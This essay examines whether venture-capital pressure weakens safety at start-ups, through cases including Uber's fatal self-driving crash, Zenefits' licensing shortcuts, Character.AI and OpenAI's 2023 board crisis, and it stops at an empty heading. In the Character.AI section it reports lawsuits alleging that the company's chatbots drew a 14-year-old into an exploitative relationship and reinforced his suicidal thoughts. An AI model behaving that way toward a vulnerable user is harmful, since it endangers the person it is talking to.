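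DualEntry's round valued it at $415 million a year after its launch, according to Reuters' *AI startup DualEntry raises $90 million to deepen ERP market push*. DualEntry (2025) said it had signed up thousands of users. Rillet's 2025 total comes from Sacra's *Rillet*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Accounting AI startup Rillet reaches unicorn status with $1 billion valuation*, reports that Rillet now has more than 600 customers.

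Campfire offers the clearest evidence that money can attract customers by itself. Its chief executive, John Glasgow, told Zaki that companies with $500 million to $1 billion in revenue liked the product but wanted proof that Campfire would survive. Their concern was sensible, because replacing an accounting system is slow and a supplier's collapse would be a serious problem. Campfire had not spent any of its first $35 million when it raised another $65 million. But Glasgow had an obvious reason to present the fundraising as something customers wanted.

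Recruits may respond the same way. All three of Campfire's first London salespeople had spent years selling older systems at NetSuite and SAP, according to a company announcement published by Fortune (2026). But a company with a good product and little publicity might also have hired them.

Campfire also set aside $5 million to buy new customers out of their existing software contracts, according to CFO Brew's *“Slack for accounting” wants to go public* (2025). Glasgow said this made "no financial sense at all", although customers liked it. John Locke of Accel said his firm had invested twice so that Campfire could be "really aggressive" in meeting demand. WeWork similarly helped tenants leave their contracts with competitors. But $5 million is tiny next to Uber's losses, and the offer does not show that Campfire sells its software below cost.

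### AI sold below the cost of computing

OpenAI did sell an AI product below cost. In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote on X that the company was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, a $200-a-month subscription, because people used it much more than expected. Each request uses computing power, so serving a heavy user can cost more than the flat subscription fee.

This was a subsidy for heavy users, but it doesn't look like predation. Altman said he had chosen the price himself and had expected to make money. OpenAI also had little hope of driving out Google, which could afford to match its prices for years.

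The case also shows why a lab's total losses are a poor test of below-cost pricing. Courts commonly compare a price with some version of incremental cost, the extra cost of supplying more of the product. That would include the computing used to answer a subscriber's questions, but generally not the money already spent on training the model. A lab could therefore lose billions of dollars a year while charging more than each answer costs it.

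### Whether capital picks the winner

Samuel Weinstein told Fortune (2023) that Uber "prevailed through burning cash, not through being better". He and Wansley point out that Lyft and even taxi companies soon had similar apps, and that many drivers and riders used more than one. But fares on Uber and Lyft rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, and Uber still had about three quarters of the ride-hailing market two years later. If riders had used Uber only for its low prices, it should have lost more of them. They may have stayed out of habit, because Uber's larger network found them a car sooner, or because subsidised fares had already driven many taxis off the road.

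Other companies had plenty of capital and still failed. WeWork raised more than $12 billion and opened offices next to its competitors' buildings, at prices they couldn't match. One competitor, NextSpace, could not raise money to compete because venture firms asked why they should fund it instead of WeWork. WeWork's capital weakened a rival but could not make WeWork profitable. After WeWork published its accounts in 2019, its planned listing collapsed, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

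Bird, a scooter rental company backed by Sequoia and Accel, reached a $1 billion valuation faster than any company before it. But Lime, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, soon put scooters on the same streets and charged less at first. Riders could switch whenever another scooter was closer or cheaper. Bird went bankrupt in 2023.

These cases suggest that capital is most powerful when rivals can't raise as much and customers find it hard to leave. The accounting start-ups meet only the second condition, and perhaps not for long. Each raised about $100 million in 2025, so none could easily outspend the other two. Older ERP systems often take six months or more to deliver benefits, which discourages customers from switching. Campfire says its new tool can move a company's main accounts in minutes (Bramwell, 2026, *Campfire Introduces Migration Agent*). If rivals build similar tools, Campfire's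 customers could leave just as easily.

Campfire raised slightly more than Rillet in 2025, so the amount raised can't alone explain Rillet's higher valuation in 2026. Rillet's investors may have spotted the better company. When Andreessen Horowitz invested, *Investing in Rillet* (Amble, Andrusko and Rampell, 2025) argued that finance teams were stuck with slow, manual software and that Rillet could automate much of their work. Rillet says its new recurring revenue doubled in the three months before its latest round. Demand also helped, because fast-growing AI companies need accounting software, as The Information's *QuickBooks Challengers Are Fetching $1 Billion Valuations* notes. But a $1 billion valuation reflects investors' expectations, and a year is too short to tell which company has won.

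To separate the effect of money from investors' skill, researchers would need to compare start-ups with similar products and revenue, some of which received a large round for a reason unrelated to their quality. For example, one start-up might have been looking for money just after a venture firm raised a new fund.

### What users gain and lose

Subsidies are good for users while they last. In the numerical example, the $300 million the start-up loses goes to its riders. Wansley and Weinstein accept that Uber's passengers benefited for years, and they aren't sure any have yet paid more than a competitive price. They also say Uber may have done some good by ending the system of limited taxi licences, which had kept fares high. When a subsidised company fails to dominate its market, as Bird did, the subsidy mainly transfers money from investors to customers.

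Other people can lose even if prices never rise above the competitive level. A driver might have bought a car because Uber's subsidised pay looked permanent, and a city might have spent less on buses because rides were cheap. Customers may also miss out on better services that rivals would have developed if they hadn't gone bankrupt. Wansley and Weinstein think the largest loss is the useful inventions that venture firms could have funded instead. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what those firms would have done with the money.

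### Pressure on testing

A race for market share makes delay expensive. Suppose a company spends $20 million a month on subsidies to keep up with a rival and plans to end them once it releases a better product. Three more months of testing would cost it $60 million, and customers might leave in the meantime. A company whose investors have presented it as the leader may also fear that a late release will make it look weak to customers and future investors.

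The most direct evidence comes from Uber, which resisted fingerprint background checks because they would have slowed driver sign-ups. Uber was fighting for market share and avoided a safety check to save time, although the check concerned drivers rather than a product.

The evidence from AI accounting is much weaker. Rillet's chief executive, Nicolas Kopp, told Lichtenberg that support staff had sometimes released a feature within two or three hours of a customer asking for it. Kopp attributed the speed to better AI tools and to engineers working closely with accountants. That leaves little time for testing, but a small change may not need much. No direct evidence shows that Rillet, Campfire or DualEntry skipped a planned test because of a competitor.

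Large funding rounds can also pay for more careful work. Campfire used part of its second round to hire AI engineers and build its own accounting model, because Glasgow thought general language models were "terrible at accounting". Its customers must show their books to auditors, so they have good reason to leave a supplier whose software makes mistakes.

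## Growth and safety at Uber, Zenefits and Character.AI

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Zenefits, another venture-backed company, sold health insurance alongside its office software and let unlicensed staff sell policies. Character.AI, also venture-backed, ran a chatbot service popular with teenagers, and several families blamed it for their children's suicides. Investor pressure could explain all three cases, but only if it led to targets and those targets led to the decisions that caused the harm.

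### Uber's self-driving car

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's lane. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

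The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking, to allow for false alarms and give the human operator time to take over. If the car could no longer avoid a crash after that second without exceeding the software's braking limit, it would sound an alert and slow gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking switched off during self-driving because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. Later tests suggested that Volvo's system could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

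This design depended on an alert operator. Uber put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut the number to one, which it said allowed it to run more cars. A new tablet had also simplified the second person's job of noting unusual events. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

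It also attributed several contributing causes to Uber's "inadequate safety culture." The self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings.

The evidence about deadlines comes from journalists who interviewed employees and saw internal documents. Uber was pushing its Arizona cars to cover more miles and wanted approval to test a driverless service there by the end of 2018, according to a New York Times report carried by ABC15. The unit's leaders also planned to give Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, a ride in April. But Autofile reports that Uber was struggling to average 20 km between human interventions, while Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, averaged nearly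 9,000 km in California.

Seven current and former employees told Business Insider that the unit's leaders feared Khosrowshahi would shut it down. In November 2017 its product team set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride during a year-end demonstration. Two days later, engineers announced they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard. Their email gave a safety reason, that sudden manoeuvres could cause crashes if other drivers were not paying attention. The timing makes it look as if they made the change to meet the product team's goal, but a smoother ride may have been only a side effect.

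There is better evidence that targets affected staffing, because using one operator per car let Uber test more cars with the same staff. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, warned executives that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Uber's records show only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, so Miller was probably also counting damage that happened while people were driving.

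The evidence that investors caused the hurry is much weaker. Benchmark and other investors had forced out Khosrowshahi's predecessor, Travis Kalanick, in June 2017, which helped bring about the change of boss that worried the unit. But The Star (2018) reported that in August 2018 investors were telling Uber to sell the unit, which was losing $125 million to $200 million a quarter. Fortune (2019) reported that they still wanted Khosrowshahi to spin it off or find outside money. Managers of a unit threatened with closure have a reason to show quick results, so these doubts could have made them hurry. However, both reports date from after the crash, and no public document shows an investor asking for more test miles or fewer operators.

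Uber returned to public roads nine months later, with two operators in each car, Volvo's braking switched on and the one-second delay removed. When Uber simulated the Tempe crash with newer software, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before impact and avoided Herzberg. Fixing these problems beforehand might therefore have required a pause of roughly nine months.

### Zenefits and the 52-hour course

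Zenefits gave away software for managing staff and earned more than 90% of its revenue from commissions on health insurance. Its salespeople needed licences to sell insurance. California required 52 hours of study before the licensing exam, and applicants had to certify under penalty of perjury that they had completed the hours.

Zenefits' founder, Parker Conrad, wrote a small program, called the macro inside the company, that kept an online course's timer running when nobody was studying. Users still had to pass the exam. According to the *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2017) from the SEC, the US securities regulator, Conrad shared the macro with some staff in June 2013, and over the next two years about 100 employees received instructions for using it. In the summer of 2014 he told his head of sales that people should stop using it, but neither man passed this on, and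 many new hires kept receiving it until late 2015.

Even if 100 people had skipped the entire course, they would have saved only 5,200 hours, about two and a half years of one person's work. Zenefits probably gained more time by letting staff talk to customers while they waited for their licences, which could take months, and by letting them sell in states where they had no licence. It later estimated that employees who may have lacked the right licence sold nearly 2,000 of about 8,000 policies in California between January 2014 and November 2015.

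By mid-2015, two and a half years after its founding, Zenefits had almost 1,500 employees and more than $20 million in annual recurring revenue. Press accounts say a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which led the company's June 2014 round, encouraged Conrad to double its 2014 revenue goal from $10 million to $20 million. The goal for 2015 was reportedly $100 million.

But Conrad had shared the macro a year before that round, and Zenefits was already selling in all 50 states without the required licences by early 2014. The larger targets did not start these habits, though they may have spread them to a much bigger workforce. The SEC also found that investors did not know about the macro. Before the $500 million round in May 2015, one investor asked how many employees had lacked licences. Zenefits replied that it was "above 90% compliance" and might face fines of $5,000 to $10,000.

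The actual penalties were about a thousand times larger. At least 40 state regulators imposed more than $11 million in penalties, but suspended about a third of that amount. New York's share was $1.2 million, partly for weak compliance controls and training, according to Fortune's *More Trouble For Zenefits Over Unlicensed Insurance Sales* (2017). The SEC fined Zenefits $450,000 and made Conrad pay about $534,000, including interest. He also surrendered his California insurance licence, according to Word & Brown.

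Investors punished Conrad more severely. In 2016 they dropped their claims in return for a larger share of Zenefits, in a deal that cut its valuation from $4.5 billion to about $2 billion. This reduced the value of his shares by roughly $67 million. Zenefits had reported itself to regulators only when it learned that a news article was coming. The SEC's order describes misled investors and broken licensing rules, but does not identify any customer who lost coverage or received bad advice.

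### Character.AI and its young users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 after the company declined to release a chatbot they had built. They founded Character.AI and opened it to the public in September 2022, with a minimum age of 13 in the United States. Users could talk to imitations of celebrities and cartoon figures, or to characters that presented themselves as therapists and doctors. In a 2023 interview, Shazeer said a company could launch an AI friend much faster than an AI doctor, because a friend was just entertainment.

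Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million round in 2023 that valued Character.AI at $1 billion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, or about $166 million over the year, which was more than it had raised in that round. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. She claimed that the chatbots drew her son into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case continue. More families sued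 over suicides and self-harm. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no court decided in those cases whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

Character.AI introduced a more restricted model for teenagers in late 2024 and barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. State attorneys general called the limits on minors incomplete and pointed out that a new owner could reverse them. They also alleged in bankruptcy court that the company had marketed its product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

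A company losing this much money had an obvious reason to keep users of any age. Duncan (2026) reports in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that minors held more than 2.1 million of Character.AI's 21 million US accounts. That is about 10%, though the true share may be higher because children can lie about their age. There is no public figure for the revenue these minors brought in, and no public evidence that Andreessen Horowitz asked for young users or opposed limits on them.

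The founders also seem to have been in a hurry before the 2023 round, since they had already left Google over its caution and released the product to teenagers. But investors' money may have made it possible to run a service that Google, with far more to lose from a scandal, had chosen not to release.

The investors exited before most of the costs were incurred. In August 2024, Google rehired Character.AI's founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that bought out the company's shareholders at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, two and a half times its 2023 valuation. The deal came six months after Setzer's death and two months before his mother sued.

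Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company blamed high costs, potential legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. It then planned to auction its users' private chats on December 1. Forty-two attorneys general objected, partly because the proposed sale did not limit what the buyer could do with the chats (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

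### Whether venture money was the cause

The evidence is weakest where investors come in.

| Link | Uber | Zenefits | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors shaped the targets | No direct evidence | Some, from press accounts | No public evidence |
| Targets led to the decision | Likely for staffing, uncertain for braking | Growth spread an existing practice | Founders wanted speed before the 2023 round |
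| The decision caused harm | Yes, as a contributing cause | Broken rules and misled investors, but no identified harm to customers | Alleged, then settled |

Similar failures happen at companies without venture investors. Boeing was a century-old listed company when two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that competition with Airbus had led Boeing to put costs and schedule ahead of safety. Like Uber, Boeing was trying to catch up with a rival and relied on people to correct an automated system's mistakes within seconds.

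General Motors controlled Cruise, another developer of self-driving cars. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. General Motors had also set ambitious goals for Cruise, saying in 2021 that it could earn $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise is an imperfect comparison because it began as a venture-backed start-up and later took money from outside investors, including SoftBank.

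Theranos, a blood-testing company, raised more than $700 million, mostly from wealthy families and other investors with little experience in medical technology, such as the Waltons and Rupert Murdoch. Some venture firms invested early, but specialists in health care largely stayed away. The company gave patients unreliable test results, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Defenders of venture capital can fairly say that expert investors were harder to fool, although FTX fooled leading venture firms.

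These cases show that companies can neglect safety without venture money. Venture money doesn't make neglect inevitable either, since thousands of venture-backed companies have had no known safety failure. It could still raise the risk. If 20 in every 10,000 venture-backed companies seriously harmed someone, compared with 10 in every 10,000 similar companies with other owners, venture backing would double the risk, even though 99.8% of venture-backed companies did no serious harm. Neither rate can be estimated from three companies chosen because something went wrong.

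### Research on financial pressure and safety

Larger studies have measured injuries to workers, which US employers have to record. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel compared listed companies' injury rates with their success in meeting stock analysts' profit forecasts. Companies that just met or narrowly beat the forecast had injury rates roughly 5% to 15% higher than those that missed it or beat it comfortably. They also gave employees more work and cut spending that managers could easily postpone. A start-up has no analysts' forecasts to meet, but a revenue goal it must reach before its next funding round could have a similar effect.

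A shortage of money can also make workplaces more dangerous. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) that injury rates rose as a company's debt grew or its cash flow fell, and dropped when it received extra cash. On this evidence, a large venture round could make a company safer. Funding does not seem to have had that effect at Uber, which had billions of dollars when it removed the second operator. Character.AI, under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, tightened its rules for minors as its money was running out.

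*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (2021), by Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Wardlaw, found that workplace injury rates at listed US companies fell by roughly 11% to 15% after buyout funds took them over. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that private investors make companies careless. The researchers suggest that leaving the stock market relieved company managers of pressure for short-term results. Buyout fund managers also earn carry, so carry alone does not seem to make workplaces more dangerous. But buyout funds can profit by running a company better, while venture funds need a few enormous winners.

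All three studies concern workers, whereas Uber and Character.AI faced claims of harm to the public. No published study seems to examine whether venture-backed companies injure customers or bystanders more often than similar companies without venture funding. Researchers could do one using product recalls, consumer complaints and regulators' penalties, comparing companies of the same age and industry. They would also have to account for venture firms' preference for new technologies, which may be riskier no matter who funds them.

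### Oversight of private start-ups

Legal scholars have argued that start-ups often escape the scrutiny that large companies normally face. In *Startup Governance* (2019), Elizabeth Pollman describes how founders, investors and employees hold overlapping roles and conflicting interests, which multiply as a company raises more rounds of funding. An investor on the board is supposed to monitor the founder, but also wants the founder's goodwill and a higher valuation. Private companies also lack the stock analysts and short sellers who look for bad news about listed ones.

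In *Corporate Adolescence* (2021), Donald Langevoort and Hillary Sale compare the largest start-ups to adolescents. They argue that investors favour confident founders who take risks, and compete to fund them by offering them more control. The company can then become large enough to do serious damage before anyone can restrain its founder. Zenefits fits this account well. It was valued at $4.5 billion and was selling insurance nationwide, and its chief executive wrote the macro.

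Listed companies can have weak boards too. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over claims that the board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

The opposing view is that founders and investors already have enough to fear from courts and from damage to their reputations. Securities law covers private companies, as the SEC's case against Zenefits showed, and Holmes went to prison. In *Disciplining Delegated Monitors* (2016), Xuan Tian, Gregory Udell and Xiaoyun Yu found that venture firms that had failed to prevent accounting fraud at listed companies they had backed later had more trouble raising money and taking other companies public. This is good evidence that reputation matters when investors lose money through fraud, but weaker evidence that it matters when a company harms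 strangers, since that harm may cost a fund's LPs nothing.

Reputations can also recover quickly. Conrad announced a new company, Rippling, in March 2017, about a year after he left Zenefits and while his SEC case was still unresolved. By 2025 investors valued it at $16.8 billion, almost four times Zenefits' peak valuation. They may have judged that he had learned from his mistakes, or that he was good at building software companies.

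Liability works best when the company can still pay and the people who profited still own shares. By late 2026, Character.AI met neither condition. Its 2023 investors had sold their shares in 2024, and anyone with an unsettled claim against the company had to compete with its other creditors for its remaining assets. The families had also sued Google, which could still pay, but few start-ups have a co-defendant with that much money.

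## OpenAI's board crisis of 2023 and the routes from investors to a lab

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He got his job back late on the fifth day. Investors' influence is easier to trace here than at Uber, Zenefits or Character.AI, because many of the people involved later testified under oath. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI in 2018, sued the company in 2024, claiming that its leaders had abandoned their charitable mission in order to enrich themselves.

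### The five days

The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever and the independent directors signed Altman's removal on Thursday, November 16, according to The Verge (2026). On Friday they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman, who lost his board seat, resigned.

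Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had no warning of Altman's firing, never got a clear explanation for it and feared a mass departure of staff (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were preparing a new company to employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

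Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation. *How Joshua Kushner created a VC powerhouse with Thrive Capital* (Beltran, 2023) reports that on Friday, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, made his first call to Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner. Lightcap expected Kushner to panic, but said Kushner only asked how he could help. The two spoke around the clock until the crisis ended. Other shareholders may have pressed harder. The newsletter Ben's Bites wrote that several major investors pushed for Altman's return to protect their shares, though its short summary is weak evidence of what any of them did.

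The directors briefly considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, recorded in October 2025, Sutskever said the two sides discussed letting Anthropic's leaders run the combined company. He opposed the idea, but the other directors were more open to it. The talks soon ended over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman. On Monday almost all of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take Altman back, and all those who had voted to remove him, except D'Angelo, left the board. Thrive's purchase later went ahead at the $86 billion valuation, according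 to Gulf News.

### How far safety was at issue

The testimony points to distrust as the main reason for the firing, although early accounts often described it as a fight between caution and speed. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He had considered removing Altman for at least a year but had waited until most directors were no longer "obviously friendly" with him. Murati, who seemed at first to have had little to do with the firing, supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots. The Verge reports that Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had reinforced the board's own about deceit, management problems and Altman's resistance to oversight.

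However, much of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes a deposition in which McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision. Three involved OpenAI's safety board, an internal group that reviewed new models. The directors believed that Altman had misrepresented the group's approval of three additions to GPT-4, had failed to tell them about a GPT-4 test in India that the group had not reviewed, and had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers considered a review of GPT-4 Turbo unnecessary.

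A fourth complaint was that Altman had delayed the appointment of an AI safety expert to the board. Toner said he generally proposed people with commercial start-up experience instead. The other two complaints were that he had released ChatGPT without telling the board first and had misreported McCauley's opinion of Toner.

This is good evidence that the directors did not trust what Altman told them about safety, but it does not show that OpenAI had released a dangerous model. The board was not trying to stop a particular launch. Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review and that he had not asked the lawyer involved. Safety therefore mattered in the dispute mainly because the directors could not oversee it if their chief executive misled them. None of the six incidents involved a request from an investor.

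### Six possible routes

Investors could still have affected OpenAI in less direct ways. The table separates six routes by which a fund's incentives could reach a lab.

| Route | Who acts | Lever | In November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and board seats | Investors with voting shares or directors | Replacing managers or blocking their plans | No formal votes, but Microsoft had a say in choosing new directors |
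| Terms of the next round | Anyone offering new money | Setting conditions, lowering the price or refusing to invest | Thrive's purchase was in doubt, but there is no public sign that it set conditions |
| Employees' share wealth | Staff who own shares | Leaving, or threatening to leave | Probably important, alongside other motives |
| Money for rivals | Investors who can fund another lab | Giving staff somewhere else to go | Clearly at work, through Microsoft |
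| Choice of founders | GPs | Deciding who can start or expand a lab | Visible only afterwards |
| Political spending | GPs and lab executives | Helping or opposing candidates | Not at work |

An investor on the board might have saved Altman, though formal votes did not. Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI, was one of several directors who left in 2023, and Sutskever said that a series of departures had made Altman's removal feasible.

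Microsoft gained influence during the negotiations over a new board. Nadella opposed two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who joined the board in 2024. He testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored his advice. He proposed mostly business leaders because, he said, "I didn't think the challenge was safety." Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI has since added Zico Kolter, an AI researcher who chairs its safety committee, to the board.

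Funding terms seem to have mattered more before the crisis than during it. Musk's lawyers, who oppose Microsoft in court, say Microsoft told Altman that OpenAI needed $100 million in revenue to secure its next $10 billion, and that OpenAI enlarged its sales and product teams to reach that figure. They also say Microsoft limited its first investment to $1 billion, rather than $2 billion, partly to press OpenAI to sell products. If these claims are accurate, Microsoft used the size and conditions of its funding to push OpenAI towards commercial products, although Microsoft was a cloud company with no carry to earn or fund to close.

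### Employees with shares to sell

During the crisis, Lightcap estimated that buying out employees' shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. The first figure averages about $33 million per employee, though most surely held much less.

Thrive's group planned to buy up to $1 billion of shares, and perhaps more, from employees and other holders, according to Heeter and Clark in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. Even if employees had sold all of that $1 billion, they would have received only about $1.3 million each on average, but they could expect the cash within weeks. Shares worth $1 million at the $86 billion valuation would have brought only about $340,000 at the $29 billion valuation of early 2023. By the Saturday after the firing, three former employees who had hoped to sell expected a lower price or no sale, according to Clark,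 Holmes and Victor in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*.

A venture investor can therefore influence a lab's staff without asking them for anything. Thrive's offer gave employees a price for their shares and an approximate date for selling them, and the board's decision threatened both. This gave employees a financial reason to want the same outcome as the investors.

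Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made it much easier for them to threaten to leave. Staff who resign from a collapsing start-up normally risk losing most of the value of their shares. Nadella testified that matching OpenAI employees' pay and equity could cost Microsoft nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar, so those who moved might have lost very little. Toner said the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors, because it made the threat to leave more credible.

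Money was not necessarily the main motive. Employees had received almost no explanation for the firing, many liked Altman, and the lab might have failed without its leaders even if its shares had kept their value. Sutskever's actions are hard to explain by money alone. He held about $4 billion of vested shares, apparently more than anyone else at the company, and still voted to remove Altman. He testified that he was not worried about losing his equity and changed sides because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed". The letter is not enough to establish why employees signed, since nearly everyone did and there is no large group of refusers to compare them with.

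### Rivals and new founders

Microsoft's new company would have been a rival lab staffed by OpenAI's employees, so the directors could have kept legal control of OpenAI and still lost almost everyone who made it valuable. When executives told the board that this would destroy the company and defeat its mission, Toner replied, according to Sutskever, that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed, and the board did not act on the idea.

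Venture funds could make a similar threat, but few could have afforded to carry it out. Microsoft had invested 100 times the nearly $130 million that Thrive first put in, and it owned the data centers OpenAI depended on. A lab that is popular with investors can also make demands of them. In October 2022, after Hoffman had co-founded a competitor called Inflection, Altman told colleagues that OpenAI could now ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to back rivals. Brockman planned to raise the condition with Patrick Collison, the co-founder of Stripe.

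Investors' choice of founders is harder to observe, because an investor who prefers ambitious people never has to tell them to hurry. Suppose ten founders want to start labs, and five would release products quickly while the other five would wait. If investors fund four of the fast founders and one of the slow ones, 80% of the new labs will move fast, even if no investor ever contacts them again.

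The experience of OpenAI's former leaders doesn't fit that pattern neatly. Sutskever left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, which promises to develop very capable AI safely. Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia were among the investors who gave it $1 billion, according to Adekoya (2025), so Sutskever's vote to fire Altman did not prevent him from raising money. But the same firms also backed faster-moving labs, so this one investment is weak evidence of which founders they prefer. Adekoya concludes that profit often outweighs voluntary safety measures at leading venture firms, but acknowledges inferring this from public statements and lobbying rather than internal evidence.

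### Political spending by investors

Investors can also try to change the rules for every lab. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a US political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, lists Andreessen Horowitz and the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale among the super PAC's early backers. The committee supports light regulation and a national law that would override state AI laws.

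Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, so labs and their backers do not all want the same laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and that the company gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

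Carry gives a GP a reason to make such donations. Suppose a law would reduce the value of a profitable fund's stakes by $1 billion. At a 20% carry rate, the GP would lose $200 million. Spending $50 million against the law would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of the law passing by more than 25 percentage points. Andreessen and Horowitz may also sincerely believe that strict rules would hold back useful technology, and they could have made the same donations for that reason alone.

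The committee's largest campaign was against Alex Bores, who co-authored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran for Congress in 2026. It spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him in the Democratic primary, while Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost. His loss may have discouraged other politicians from writing AI laws, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the nomination did not go to an opponent of regulation.

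Leading the Future then spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in seats its candidates were likely to win anyway. Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two linked committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". In *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) counted nine losses for the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency committees in the first twelve competitive races called. This is weak evidence about Leading the Future, because cryptocurrency groups supplied about $170 million of the $250 million total.

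By October, some of the people behind the effort had lost enthusiasm. According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Brockman told staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million. The committee had just over $20 million left after the election, which it can spend on later races, so the 2026 results do not show what such spending might eventually achieve.

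### Labs that would hurry anyway

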